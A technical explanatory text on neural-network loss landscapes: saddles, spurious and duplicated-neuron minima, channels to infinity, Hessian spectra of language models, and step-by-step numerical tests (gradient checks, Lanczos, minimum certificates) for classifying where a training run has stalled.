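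For each neuron s in the next layer, let Dₛ be the sum over examples of σ′(w·xₖ)xₖ, with each term multiplied by the derivative of the loss with respect to that neuron's weighted sum. At a stationary point of the narrow network, Σₛ vₛDₛ = 0, where vₛ is the weight to neuron s. If the next layer has only one neuron and its vₛ is not zero, Dₛ must be zero, but if it has several, nonzero terms can cancel.

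If Dₛ is nonzero, some change to the copies' weights lowers the loss. Let p measure how far their input weights move apart, and q how far their output weights to neuron s move apart. The loss then changes by an expression of the form gp² + 2hpq. Because h is nonzero and there is no q² term, some values of p and q make this expression negative. For instance, p² + 0.2pq equals −1 at p = 1 and q = −10, and it stays negative when both numbers are scaled down.

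For a neuron between two layers of 100 neurons each, setting every Dₛ to zero means satisfying 10,000 equations. Petzka and Sminchisescu therefore expect most split points in deep networks to be saddles. Fukumizu, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2019), in *Semi-flat minima and saddle points by embedding neural networks to overparameterization*, reach a similar conclusion for networks with several outputs.

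ReLU networks behave differently because σ″ is zero away from the kink. Fukumizu and colleagues prove that adding inactive ReLU neurons always preserves a minimum, while copying an active one turns it into a saddle under mild conditions. One exception is when the network has a single output, the copied neuron's output weight is not zero, and no example lies on its kink. After any small change to the weights, the copies are still active on the same examples, so the single neuron could have produced their combined output with slightly different weights, and the point remains a minimum. The 200,000-neuron network that settled on a straight line was stuck for much the same reason.

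### What one extra neuron does in a teacher-student network

Splitting shows what happens to an old minimum, but the wider network may have other minima nearby. Arjevani and Field (2022), in *Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, study both questions in Safran and Shamir's setting, with Gaussian inputs and d orthogonal teacher neurons. Many of the spurious minima there are highly symmetric, so one can calculate their curvatures for every d at once.

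At the most symmetric of these minima, relabelling the inputs and the student neurons in the same way leaves the weights unchanged. For large d, each student neuron points almost directly away from its own teacher neuron. Adding one student neuron turns these minima into saddles. When d is large, one important group of Hessian eigenvalues has three values before the neuron is added, about 0.091, 0.25 and d/4, each occurring d − 1 times. Afterwards the group has four values, one of which is negative, at (−1 − √5)/(4π) + ¼, or about −0.0075.

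The downward curvature is weak, so gradient flow needs about 1,800 time units to increase a displacement from 10⁻⁶ to 1. Arjevani and Field also find that the loss at these points stays essentially the same, so a run that arrives at one can still spend a long time on a plateau. But removing this family may make little difference in practice, because SGD from ordinary random starts did not reach it even at equal width.

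A less symmetric family of minima, in which one neuron differs from the rest, is harder to remove. At equal width, these minima exist for d ≥ 6. With one extra neuron, they still exist for d ≥ 8. Adding a second extra neuron turns them all into saddles.

Huang's (2026) master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, *Mean-Field Analysis of Loss Landscapes in Overparameterized Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, tracks how the families of misdirected neurons from the previous section change as the student gets wider, again with 17 teacher neurons. Adding one neuron to the student reduced the share of runs that ended with one misdirected neuron from 27.5% to zero. The share that ended with two fell from 29.1% to 2.1%, and the share with three fell from 18.9% to 10.8%. The share with four rose slightly, from 7.6% to 9.0%.

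Huang found no stable solution with one misdirected neuron when the network had one extra neuron. This is hard to reconcile with the minima that Arjevani and Field found for d ≥ 8, since their less symmetric family also has one exceptional neuron. The two families may differ once the extra neuron is present, or the surviving minima may have basins too small for random starts to land in.

Huang also examined the landscape between minima with the string method. This method places a chain of intermediate states between two fixed end points and moves each state downhill while keeping the states evenly spaced. At equal width, the chain between two equivalent minima crossed visible barriers. With one extra neuron, the interior of the chain often moved down towards the global minimum, although the end points still seemed to have very narrow basins. Huang treats these results as exploratory because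 they depend on numerical precision and the number of intermediate states.

### Minima with a level way out

A run can sometimes leave a surviving minimum without increasing the loss. Suppose H is positive definite and a neuron has been split with λ = ½, so the point is a local minimum. Transferring output weight from one copy to the other changes λ but not the loss. Once λ exceeds 1, the point is a saddle, and moving the copies apart lowers the loss.

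Petzka and Sminchisescu call a connected set of such minima a non-attracting region, adapting a 1999 definition by Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and Boers. There are points arbitrarily close to the region from which some path leads to a lower loss without the loss ever rising. If a region is attracting, every path that starts nearby and descends as far as it can ends in the region.

Their illustration is the function x²(1 − y²). On the line x = 0, every point with y between −1 and 1 is a local minimum with value zero. Beyond y = 1, the function falls as x moves away from zero. If a kick moves a run from (0, 0.5) to (0.1, 0.5), gradient flow returns it to the line at about (0, 0.503), slightly closer to the edge at y = 1. A run can therefore get stuck on the line. But if it keeps receiving kicks of 0.1 along x, in either direction, and settles after each one, it passes the edge after the 64th kick.

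Petzka and Sminchisescu built a region of this kind in a deep network. They used a network with two hidden layers of five neurons each to label 20 training examples, then trained a network with one neuron per hidden layer until it reached a local minimum with a total loss of 4.817. After checking the conditions on the inner Hessian, they added 20 copies of each hidden neuron. The wide network could have fitted the data perfectly, yet none of 5,000 random directions lowered the loss. Shifting output weight between copies then took the network to a saddle at the same loss, where most random directions increased the loss but some decreased it.

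In some very wide networks, every spurious minimum has a path out along which the loss never rises. Petzka and Sminchisescu prove this for sigmoid and tanh networks in which one hidden layer has more neurons than there are training examples and no later layer is wider than the one before it. After an arbitrarily small change to any setting of the weights, such a path leads to zero loss. But gradient descent need not follow it out of a spurious minimum, because the path starts with a level stretch where the gradient is zero.

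They expect the noise in SGD to carry a run out of such a region eventually. But Sato, Tsutsui and Fujiwara (2020), in *Noise-induced degeneration in online learning*, found that in the model of Fukumizu and Amari the noise can create a plateau near sets of duplicated neurons. This plateau makes learning much slower than it is under gradient descent without noise.

### How often runs end at duplicated neurons

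In *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes*, Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues (2025) measured how often ordinary training reaches the stable part of a plateau. They trained networks with one to five hidden neurons on a function of two inputs, following gradient flow from standard random initializations. When the neurons had no bias terms, 10% to 30% of runs ended with two or more neurons that had identical input weights. Networks of different widths often reached exactly the same loss because they computed the same function.

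Such end points almost disappeared when the neurons had offsets. An offset adds a row and a column to the inner Hessian, so one more eigenvalue must have the same sign as the others. Most networks in practice have offsets and far more than two inputs, which makes minima with exact copies unlikely.

### Channels that look like minima

Many runs in these experiments ended near a different structure, which Martinelli and colleagues call a channel to infinity. In such a channel, two neurons' input weights move closer together while their output weights grow without limit in opposite directions, and the loss keeps falling, but extremely slowly.

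To see why this can lower the loss, write the two input weight vectors as w + εΔ and w − εΔ, where Δ has length 1, and let the output weights be c/2 + a/(2ε) and c/2 − a/(2ε). As ε shrinks, the pair's output approaches

cσ(w·x) + a(Δ·x)σ′(w·x).

The second term is a derivative of the neuron's output, and the two neurons approximate that derivative with a difference. The term, known as a gated linear unit, is a linear function of the input multiplied by σ′(w·x), which switches the function on or off. With a = 1 and c = 0, the output weights must be ±50 for ε = 0.01 and ±500 for ε = 0.001, and they would have to be infinite for an exact match.

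Far along a channel, the loss exceeds its limit by an amount proportional to ε², and its slope along the output weights is proportional to ε³. As ε shrinks, the largest curvature, which is in a different direction, grows like 1/ε². Gradient descent with step size η cannot go much beyond the point where this curvature reaches 2/η, so it stalls at an ε proportional to √η. The stopping point looks like a flat local minimum with finite weights, but the gradient there is not zero.

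These channels are parallel to the lines of split points, and a training run can enter a channel from one of those lines. In one example, Martinelli and colleagues split a neuron at a local minimum of a network with three hidden neurons, using a share of 1.5. They nudged the weights by 10⁻⁵ along the direction with the most negative curvature. Gradient flow reached an ordinary minimum from one side of the saddle and entered a channel from the other.

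To find out how common channels are from random starts, they trained 4,420 small networks with smooth activation functions and one to three hidden layers. They counted a run as being in a channel if it met three conditions:

- The length of the weight vector exceeded 1,000.
- Two neurons had input weights with a cosine distance (one minus the cosine of the angle between them) below 0.001.
- More than 90% of each late update, measured by its length, involved only the weights that form the channel.

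They report a substantial probability of ending in a channel on every dataset they tried, and a higher probability when the target function was rougher. In the deeper networks, channels appeared in every hidden layer, sometimes in several layers at once.

Ending in a channel is not necessarily a failure, since the final losses in channels were similar to those at ordinary minima. In a two-neuron example with a target function that rises in two steps, the best fit lies at the end of a channel, and even a small penalty on large weights would keep training from reaching it. Gradient flow never stopped in any of the channels. When Martinelli and colleagues moved a run along a channel faster by repeatedly halving ε, the loss kept falling towards a limit, which suggests a local minimum at infinity. They expect channels in large models too, but had not yet measured how common channels are there.

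## Are large networks held up by saddles, by local minima or by neither?

No measurement so far shows that saddles or local minima are what slows the training of large networks. The language models that researchers have examined still have directions of downward curvature late in training, so they have not settled at local minima, but there is little sign that they stop at saddles either. Very uneven curvature and noisy gradients explain slow progress at least as well. The view that saddles are the main obstacle spread around 2014, based on proofs for linear networks, an argument about random functions and measurements on small networks.

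### What the proofs for linear networks cover

Baldi and Hornik proved in 1989 that a linear network with one hidden layer, trained on squared error, has saddles but no spurious local minima. Kawaguchi extended this to linear networks of any depth in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima* (2016).

Much of the reason can be seen with one hidden layer, where the network multiplies its input by W₂W₁. The loss is a convex (bowl-shaped) function of this product, so any local minimum with respect to the product is global. If W₁ is square and invertible, adding ΔW₁⁻¹ to W₂ changes the product by Δ. Small weight changes can then produce any small change in the product, so a local minimum for the weights is also one for the product. With square matrices, stationary points above the lowest loss can occur only where neither matrix is invertible, as at a = b = 0 in the two-weight chain. The rest of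 the proof shows that these points are saddles.

This argument fails for ReLU networks, because small changes to a dead neuron's weights do not change the output. Kawaguchi also analysed a non-linear model, but *Spurious Local Minima of Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (2018) notes that this analysis depends on two further assumptions.

### The argument from random functions

For non-linear networks, the case for saddles came from statistical physics. *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* (Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues, 2014) drew on two 2007 papers, one by Bray and Dean and one by Fyodorov and Williams, about smooth functions drawn at random from a Gaussian distribution. Each stationary point of such a function has a loss and an index, the fraction of its Hessian eigenvalues that are negative, which is 0 at a local minimum.

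If each of N eigenvalues were independently positive or negative with equal probability, all of them would be positive with probability 2⁻ᴺ, which is about one in a thousand for N = 10 and one in 10³⁰ for N = 100.

The eigenvalues are not independent, and their signs depend on the loss. The eigenvalues of a large random matrix have a semicircular distribution centred at zero. Bray and Dean found the same semicircle at the stationary points of their random functions, but shifted further to the right as the loss falls. For a semicircle of radius 1, 50% of the eigenvalues are negative when the centre is at 0, 20% when it is at 0.5, 2% when it is at 0.9 and none when it is at 1. Stationary points with a high loss are therefore almost always saddles with many downhill directions, and local minima occur only at losses close to the global minimum.

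All this assumes that the loss behaves like a typical random function, and Dauphin and colleagues themselves asked whether practical problems meet that condition. A network's loss depends on its architecture and data, which create regular structures such as dead and duplicated neurons. Counting stationary points also doesn't show how often runs reach each kind, because a rare kind can have a large basin of attraction. In Safran and Shamir's experiments, 94% of runs with 20 neurons ended at spurious minima, although the errors there were low enough to be consistent with a random function. Boursier and Flammarion's three-example dataset is a clearer exception, because networks of any width trained on it can end at a local minimum with loss well above zero.

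### Neural networks as spin glasses

Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues (2014), in *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks*, tried to derive the random-function picture from the structure of a ReLU network. They wrote the output as a sum over all paths from an input to the output. Each path contributes its input times the product of the weights along it, or nothing if a neuron on the path is inactive. They then made several assumptions:

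- The input to each path is an independent Gaussian number, although in a real network one input feeds many paths.
- Every path is active with the same probability, independently of the inputs.
- The network has relatively few distinct weights, which are spread almost evenly over the paths.
- The sum of the squared weights is fixed.

The loss then has the same form as the energy of a spherical spin glass, a physical model of a magnet with irregularly aligned spins. Mathematicians had already worked out where the stationary points of this energy lie. When the network is large, all stationary points with only a few downhill directions fall in a narrow band just above the global minimum. For three layers of weights, the calculated band runs from −1.657 to −1.633 on a scale where the average loss is zero, so its top is only about 1.5% shallower than the global minimum. Stationary points above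 the band are almost certainly saddles with many downhill directions.

The second assumption, that every path is active with the same probability regardless of the input, removes the feature that makes ReLU networks difficult. The average output is then that of a linear network multiplied by a constant, so no neuron can be dead or linear on a particular dataset. Choromanska and colleagues described their assumptions as possibly unrealistic. In later work on the same theory, *The Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks with General Activation Functions* (Baskerville, Keating and colleagues, 2020) calls them very strong, and *Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces of neural networks* (2023) calls several of them undesirable.

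### The measurements of 2014

Choromanska and colleagues also trained 1,000 networks with one hidden layer of 25 to 500 neurons on MNIST images of handwritten digits, reduced to 10 × 10 pixels. After 200 epochs of SGD, the rescaled test losses varied less among the larger networks than among the smaller ones. For networks with 10 to 100 hidden neurons, they computed the Hessian at the end of training and counted eigenvalues with absolute values below 0.001 as zero. About 1% of the eigenvalues were negative, so a network with 25 hidden neurons, which has roughly 2,750 weights, may still have had a few dozen directions in which the loss curved downward.

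These results fit the theory but do not test its main claim. Test loss measures performance on new data, so it cannot show how close the training loss came to its global minimum. The correlation between training and test loss fell from 0.76 with 25 neurons to 0.41 with 500.

Dauphin and colleagues looked for stationary points directly, using small networks trained on reduced versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10. For MNIST they ran 200 searches, half starting near the paths of earlier training runs and half from random weights. For CIFAR-10 they started from the weights of 100 networks trained for between 10 and 300 epochs. Points with higher loss had a higher index, as the theory of random functions predicts. However, the distribution of eigenvalues was not a semicircle, and many eigenvalues were close to zero.

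Their search used Newton's method, which divides the gradient's component along each eigenvector of the Hessian by the corresponding eigenvalue. On 5x² − y², whose curvatures are 10 and −2, it reaches the saddle at the origin in one step from any starting point. This helps in finding saddles but harms training, so Dauphin and colleagues proposed a saddle-free Newton method, which divides by the absolute value of the eigenvalue. One full step then takes (x, y) to (0, 2y), moving the run away from the saddle in the downhill direction.

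SGD stalled at a mean squared error of 1.0 on an autoencoder with seven hidden layers (a network that learns to reproduce its input). Continuing the run with the saddle-free method lowered the error to 0.57, below the previous best of 0.69. The same switch also sharply reduced the loss of a recurrent network with 120 hidden neurons, which processed text one character at a time. Continuing that run with a damped Newton method instead achieved little, which suggests that negative curvature mattered. But the saddle-free method also takes larger steps along flat directions that curve upward, so the improvement does not prove that SGD had stalled near a saddle.

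### Gradient-flat points

To measure the index of a stationary point, one must first find it. *Critical Point-Finding Methods Reveal Gradient-Flat Regions of Deep Network Losses* (Frye, Simon and colleagues, 2020) showed that the usual searches often fail. Some of these searches minimise ½‖∇F‖², half the squared length of the gradient. The gradient of this quantity is H∇F, where H is the Hessian of F. It is zero at every stationary point, but also at gradient-flat points, where H maps a nonzero gradient to zero. Newton-type searches can stall at gradient-flat points too. The loss still slopes there, and to first order its slope stays the same as one moves along the gradient.

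One part of the example that Frye and colleagues use is the function

f(x) = ¼x⁴ − 3x² + 9x,

with slope x³ − 6x + 9 and curvature 3x² − 6. Its only stationary point is the minimum at x = −3. At x = √2 ≈ 1.41 the curvature is zero and the slope is 3.34. A small move in either direction makes the slope steeper, so a search for ever smaller slopes stops there. Plain Newton's method does no better from x = 2: it jumps to 1.17 and then to 3.04. Gradient descent on f itself has no difficulty and passes through √2 on its way to −3.

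To see how common such points are, Frye and colleagues ran 100 searches on the loss of an autoencoder with hidden layers of 8 and 16 neurons, trained on 10,000 MNIST images reduced to 4 × 4 pixels. Each search used a refined Newton method with a limit of 500 iterations.

| Where the search ended | Share of searches |
|---|---|
| likely stationary point (squared gradient below 10⁻¹⁰) | 14% |
| gradient-flat region | 28% |
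| neither | 58% |

In 89 of the 100 searches, at least one point scored above 0.9 on a measure of gradient-flatness whose maximum is 1. One search ended in a gradient-flat region with a squared gradient of 0.00002, smaller than any seen while training the network. A loose threshold on the gradient would have classified this point as stationary.

The points from the searches that were most gradient-flat showed the pattern Dauphin and colleagues had reported, a higher index at higher loss, even though most of them were not stationary. The few points that were probably stationary did not follow this pattern. They all had the same loss as a network with all its weights at zero, and their index was low but not zero. On a linear network, where the true stationary points are known, the searches worked only with a strict threshold on the gradient. When Frye and colleagues accepted squared gradients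 of up to 0.01, they got the wrong relation between loss and index there too.

Dauphin and colleagues did not report a threshold, and their saddle-free method appears to have stopped at a gradient of about 1, only ten times smaller than during training. Their points may therefore have been gradient-flat, in which case the predicted link between loss and index remains untested. In another experiment, Frye and colleagues found a clear exception to the claim that large networks have no bad minima. A network with 1,160 weights could fit random labels for all 50 images, but one search found a local minimum with a loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.693, the loss of guessing between two labels.

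### Saddles that are good enough

In *Are Saddles Good Enough for Deep Learning?*, Sankar and Balasubramanian (2017) proposed that successful training normally ends at saddles. They trained networks with 25 hidden neurons on MNIST and on features that a larger network had extracted from CIFAR-10 images. They stopped each run when the error changed by less than 0.001 from one epoch to the next, then computed all the eigenvalues of the Hessian.

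The MNIST network had 19,885 weights. Trained with momentum, which adds part of the previous step to each new one, it reached 96% accuracy and ended with an average of 15,877 positive eigenvalues, 2,383 negative ones and about 1,600 zeros. Across three optimisers, the share of negative eigenvalues ranged from 11% to 16% on MNIST and from 4% to 23% on CIFAR-10. Sankar and Balasubramanian concluded that networks converge to degenerate saddles, which have some zero eigenvalues, and that these are good enough in practice.

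The negative eigenvalues rule out local minima, unless they are rounding errors. They do not show that the end points were saddles, where the gradient is zero, because the runs stopped when the change in error was small, not when the gradient was small. For example, cos θ has a curvature of −0.54 at θ = 1, but its slope there is −0.84, so the point is not a stationary point.

The avoidance theorem for random starts is also evidence against their interpretation, at least for plain gradient descent, because a saddle with some zero eigenvalues is still strict if it also has a negative one. The simplest explanation for all three optimisers is that the runs were still descending slowly when they stopped. Their results do show that a network can become usefully accurate without reaching a local minimum.

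### Slow training without saddles or minima

In *Qualitatively characterizing neural network optimization problems* (2014), Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe found no evidence that a local minimum or a saddle had slowed SGD. They suspected poor conditioning and noisy gradients instead, a different conclusion from the one Dauphin and colleagues reached the same year. Goodfellow and colleagues trained seven models that did well on benchmarks, including a recurrent network for text, and computed the loss along the straight line from each model's starting weights to its final weights. On most of these lines the loss fell smoothly. One convolutional network had a low barrier near the start. In another model the line crossed a high local minimum, but SGD's path went around it. In a third, a steep, narrow canyon shaped SGD's path.

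A run can spend a long time near a saddle even if the line is smooth, because the line shows loss against distance, not time. In the two-weight chain, the loss along a = b = t is (1 − t²)², which falls smoothly from t = 0 to t = 1, yet a run that starts very close to zero spends most of its time near the saddle. Goodfellow and colleagues also chose models known to train well, and they acknowledge that SGD may work well only where such obstacles are absent. In *Revisiting "Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems"*, Frankle (2020) repeated and extended the experiments and concluded that the original findings describe the relatively easy MNIST setting and that modern settings behave differently.

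Poor conditioning means that the curvature differs greatly between directions. The sharpest direction limits the step size to about 2/λ_max, where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, so gradient descent makes slow progress along much flatter directions. If a direction has a millionth of the largest curvature, gradient descent at this limit needs about 500,000 steps to reduce the distance to the minimum along it by a factor of e. The loss curve can therefore look flat for a long time even if every eigenvalue is positive.

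Trained networks have very uneven curvature. *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (Arjevani, 2026) describes a persistent pattern in which many eigenvalues lie near zero and a few outliers lie far from them. *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (Meterez, Nair and colleagues, 2026) reports eigenvalues spanning six orders of magnitude in a language model with 150 million weights. The paper also found that in the Gauss-Newton matrix, the part of the Hessian with no negative curvature, the eigenvalues beyond the largest ones fell roughly in inverse proportion to their rank. Adam's rescaling of the gradient did not change the shape of this tail, so it does not remove the unevenness.

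Lowering the learning rate moves a run away from the edge of stability only temporarily. Cohen and colleagues report that, in full-batch gradient descent, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian starts rising immediately after the change and stops only at the higher limit set by the new learning rate. The run then moves even more slowly along flat directions than before. But a run at the edge of stability has not reached a bad stationary point, since its loss still falls over time.

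### Negative curvature in language models

Several groups measured the Hessian in language models in 2026. In *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (2026), Cai, Huang and colleagues studied pretraining runs of models with up to 787 million weights and found persistent negative curvature in every run. The most negative eigenvalue was generally less than a tenth the size of the largest positive one.

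They call this state the edge of convexity. On a second-order approximation of the loss, a displacement along a direction with eigenvalue −γ grows by a factor of 1 + ηγ at each step, as it does near a strict saddle. Training on the approximation therefore diverges at every learning rate, while training on the actual loss remains stable.

This makes it unlikely that the models were slowly leaving one saddle. At the edge of stability, plain gradient descent has λ_max ≈ 2/η. Even if the most negative eigenvalue is only a hundredth as large, displacement along its eigenvector grows by 2% per step and increases a millionfold in about 700 steps. Pretraining usually takes far longer. More probably, the downhill directions change as the weights move, or the loss soon stops curving downward along them. Strong gradient noise could in principle also hold a run near a saddle, as in the small examples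 of Ziyin and colleagues.

Meterez and colleagues examined their model after 10%, 50% and 100% of training, at batch sizes of 1, 64 and 1,024. The spectrum hardly changed in the second half of training, and it included negative eigenvalues. When they took Adam's rescaling into account, the negative eigenvalues were as large as the positive ones at batch size 64 and much larger at 1,024. The corresponding directions lay almost entirely in one type of layer, where they suspect some neurons are nearly dead. Adam divides each gradient by the typical size of recent ones, which is close to zero for such neurons, so even slight curvature appears enormous. Cai and colleagues also find that negative curvature persists, but they report that it is small relative to the positive curvature.

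Meterez and colleagues tested whether a model without negative curvature could predict training progress. They replaced the loss at a checkpoint with a convex quadratic based on the Gauss-Newton matrix and continued training on that. At batch size 64, starting from 90% of training, the quadratic predicted the fall in the true loss to within 10% over the next 8.4% of the run. Starting from the halfway point, it failed almost immediately. Late in training, then, the loss falls much as it would if it were convex, and escape along directions of negative curvature contributes little. The agreement is better at that stage partly because the learning rate has dropped and the weights move less. The early failures do not prove that negative curvature matters there, since other changes in the loss could also cause them.

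The two groups also differ about small batches. Cai and colleagues find that the edge of stability disappears when the batch size is small enough or the learning rate has fallen far enough. Meterez and colleagues varied both the batch size and the learning rate and found that small-batch training is also close to instability, but because of gradient noise.

The largest model examined is OpenAI's open-weight model with 120 billion weights. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, found extremely large negative eigenvalues in its Hessian. They used only ten steps of the Lanczos method, which estimates eigenvalues from products of the Hessian with vectors, while Meterez and colleagues used 1,200. Granziol and Juarev also computed the loss on a public collection of Wikipedia text, because they did not know the model's training data, and a minimum of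 the training loss need not be a minimum of the loss on other text. They call their plot "only indicative".

### Do these runs reach stationary points at all?

Some common training set-ups have no ordinary stationary points. Weight decay adds a penalty (c/2)‖θ‖² to the loss, where c > 0. Many networks also contain normalisation layers, which make the output independent of the overall size of the weights before them. If ζ is such a group of weights, shrinking it reduces the penalty without changing the original loss, so the total loss always has a slope of c‖ζ‖ along ζ. *Understanding the unstable convergence of gradient descent* (2022) concludes that no stationary point exists unless ζ is zero. In practice, normalisation layers include a small constant to prevent division by zero. This constant allows some stationary points, but their curvature is too high for gradient descent to settle there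 at ordinary step sizes.

A network's behaviour can still become steady even if its weights never reach a stationary point. *On the generalization of learning algorithms that do not converge* (2022) describes runs in which the weights keep moving while some properties of the learned function settle into a stable distribution.

Gradient measurements are mixed. The gradient hardly fell during GPT-2's training, as mentioned earlier, but *Reevaluating Theoretical Analysis Methods for Optimization in Deep Learning* also reports that it decreased for the language model BERT when trained with AdamW. A decreasing gradient is consistent with a run approaching a stationary point but does not show that it reached one. In *Lying Is Just a Phase* (2026), gradient norms for trained Pythia models range from 89.4 at 70 million weights to 20.2 at 1 billion and 21.7 at 2.8 billion. These were measured on text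 outside the training set, where the gradient would not be zero even at an exact minimum of the training loss.

Language models may well pass near stationary points earlier in training. In a simplified transformer, *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (2025) proves that solutions using too little context are nearly stationary. Runs usually don't end near such points, because pretraining tends to stop when a planned amount of text has been used. In the experiments of Meterez and colleagues, the loss approached a limit of about 2.50, and the gap between the loss and that limit shrank roughly in inverse proportion to training time. At that rate, training twice as long would have halved the gap, so the loss was still falling when the runs ended.

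## How can you tell which kind of point a given run is stuck at?

The first step is to check that the gradient is close to zero, and the second is to apply the second-derivative test. The test is inconclusive on many networks because some curvatures are zero or the loss has kinks. The later steps deal with these cases.

### Step 1: Check that the run is near a stationary point

The relevant gradient is computed over the whole training set, with dropout and other random elements switched off. The gradient of a single batch does not go to zero even at an exact minimum, because the gradients of individual examples point in different directions and cancel only in the full sum.

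How small the gradient must be to show that a run is near a critical point depends on the curvature. In a bowl of curvature λ, the distance to the bottom is the size of the gradient divided by λ. If the gradient is 10⁻⁵, the bottom is 10⁻⁵ away when the curvature is 1, but 0.1 away when the curvature is 10⁻⁴.

Checking whether the loss is still falling requires double precision. At a loss of about 0.5, single precision cannot register changes much below 3 × 10⁻⁸. A run that has moved 0.001 along a direction with curvature −0.01 has lowered its loss by only 5 × 10⁻⁹, so the loss can look constant while the run is leaving a saddle.

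The next step is to continue training with full batches and small steps. The gradient keeps shrinking near a minimum, but it shrinks and then grows again when a run passes a saddle. In *MLPGradientFlow*, Brea, Martinelli and colleagues (2023) suggest switching to a second-order method such as Newton's after a while, because it converges faster. Such methods can also converge to a saddle or stall at a gradient-flat point, so it is worth checking that the weights have not moved far from where the run stalled.

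Even this may not be conclusive. Brea and colleagues trained small student networks, and almost 20% of the runs had not fully converged after 10,000 steps of an accurate gradient-flow solver and up to 300,000 steps of Newton's method. A student that matches its teacher should reach a mean squared error of about 10⁻³² in double precision. Some runs stopped with errors between 10⁻³⁰ and 10⁻¹⁶, and it was unclear whether they were at local minima or still converging to a global one.

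If the gradient norm levels off above zero, the run is not at a smooth stationary point. The step size may be too large, the run may be at a ReLU kink (step 5), or it may have entered a channel to infinity.

### Step 2: Estimate the smallest Hessian eigenvalue

For a network with up to a few thousand weights, compute the whole Hessian and all its eigenvalues. With a million weights the Hessian has 10¹² entries, which is too many to store on most machines. But its product with a vector v takes only two gradients:

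Hv ≈ (∇F(θ + hv) − ∇F(θ − hv)) / 2h,

where h is a small number. Automatic differentiation gives the exact product at a similar cost. The Lanczos method estimates the extreme eigenvalues from such products alone:

1. Draw a random vector q₁ of length 1.
2. In round k, compute Hqₖ and its component along qₖ, which is αₖ = qₖ·Hqₖ.
3. Subtract from Hqₖ its components along qₖ and qₖ₋₁. Call the length of the remainder βₖ, and divide the remainder by βₖ to get qₖ₊₁.
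4. After m rounds, build an m × m matrix with the α's on the diagonal, the β's directly above and below it, and zeros elsewhere. Its smallest eigenvalue is the estimate.

The estimate is the lowest curvature among all directions that combine q₁ to qₘ, so apart from rounding errors it can be too high but never too low. A negative estimate proves that the loss curves downward in some direction, while a positive one may only mean that the method has not run long enough.

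Suppose the true eigenvalues are 10, 1 and −0.5, and q₁ has equal components along all three eigenvectors. The estimate is 3.5 after one round, 0.13 after two and −0.5 after three, so stopping after two rounds would miss the negative eigenvalue.

Large networks need many more rounds. If one of a million eigenvalues is −0.01 and the rest lie between 0 and 100, the method's standard error bound guarantees a negative estimate only after about 600 rounds. Ten rounds, as in the measurement on OpenAI's 120-billion-weight model, can reveal a large negative eigenvalue but cannot rule out small ones.

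A tolerance τ should cover two errors. The first is rounding error, which in single precision is at least about 10⁻⁷ times the largest eigenvalue. If the largest eigenvalue is 1,000, the rounding error is at least about 10⁻⁴, so an estimate of −10⁻⁵ doesn't show that an eigenvalue is negative. The second error comes from measuring the Hessian near the stationary point instead of at it. If the Hessian changes by at most ρ per unit of distance and the stationary point is a distance s away, the eigenvalues there can differ from the measured ones by up to ρs.

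An estimate μ below −τ indicates a strict saddle. Otherwise, the iteration continues until ‖Hv − μv‖ is below τ, where v is the direction that goes with μ. This check shows only that μ is close to some eigenvalue, not necessarily the smallest, so the iteration is then repeated from a second random vector. An estimate that stays above τ suggests a minimum, and one between −τ and τ leads to step 4.

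### Step 3: Certify a minimum

A run never reaches a stationary point exactly, so a small gradient and positive eigenvalues do not by themselves prove that a minimum exists nearby. Safran and Shamir used a lemma to prove that minima did exist near the points found in their teacher-student experiments.

Suppose the gradient has length at most ε and the smallest eigenvalue is λ, which must be positive. Suppose also that within a distance α, the third derivative of the loss along any straight line from the current weights is at most B in absolute value. By Taylor's theorem, moving a distance t (up to α) in any direction changes the loss by at least

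−εt + ½λt² − (B/6)t³.

The first term is the most that the slope can lower the loss. The second is the least that the upward curvature adds, and the third is the most that changes in the curvature can take away. The slope wins at very small distances and the third term at large ones. In between, the sum is positive for some t if 9λ² is greater than 24Bε. Safran and Shamir ask for slightly more, namely

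9λ² ≥ 25Bε,

and define the radius

r = (3λ − √(9λ² − 25Bε)) / 2B.

If r is less than α, every point at distance r has a higher loss than the centre. The point with the lowest loss in the ball of radius r must then lie strictly inside the ball, so it is a local minimum.

For example, suppose a run on the loss ¼y⁴ − ½y², which has a minimum at y = 1, stops at y = 1.001. The slope there is 0.0020 and the curvature is 2.006. The third derivative is 6y, which is at most 6.6 up to y = 1.1, so B = 6.6 and α = 0.099. Then 9λ² is about 36.2 and 25Bε is about 0.33, so the condition holds and r is about 0.0021. By the lemma, there is a minimum within 0.0021 of the stopping point. The true distance is 0.001.

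The flatter the minimum, the smaller the gradient has to be. With B = 6.6 and λ = 0.001, the gradient must be below about 5 × 10⁻⁸. If the gradient is too large, the point may still be a minimum, and further training may lower the gradient enough to prove it.

Safran and Shamir ran gradient descent until the gradient for each neuron was at most 10⁻⁹, then checked the conditions for a minimum with software that guarantees its numerical accuracy. Every minimum they verified lay within 2 × 10⁻⁶ of the point where the run stopped. At any network size, at most 2.4% of runs ended at candidates they could not verify.

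The lemma does not show that a minimum is spurious, so Safran and Shamir also bounded how far the loss can fall within the radius r. If the loss at the stopping point is greater than this bound, the minimum cannot have zero loss. On ordinary data, the lowest possible loss is unknown, but a clearly lower loss from another run of the same network shows that the minimum is spurious.

Two conditions make the certificate hard to use on ordinary networks. The limit B must hold in every direction throughout the ball, and sampling a few directions only estimates it. λ must also be strictly positive. Safran and Shamir fixed all output weights at 1, which removes one common source of zero eigenvalues.

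### Step 4: Deal with zero eigenvalues

ReLU neurons have a rescaling symmetry, along which the loss is flat. Yun and colleagues show that, as a result, the Hessian of a ReLU network with one hidden layer has a zero eigenvalue at every stationary point where the loss is smooth. In the one-neuron network at a = w = 1, all four entries of the Hessian are 1, so its eigenvalues are 2 and 0. The eigenvector for 0 is (1, −1), which is tangent to the curve aw = 1.

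These zeros are harmless, and restricting steps 2 and 3 to directions perpendicular to the symmetry directions removes them. Rescaling can move any nearby point into this restricted set without changing the loss, so a minimum in that set is also a minimum among all weights.
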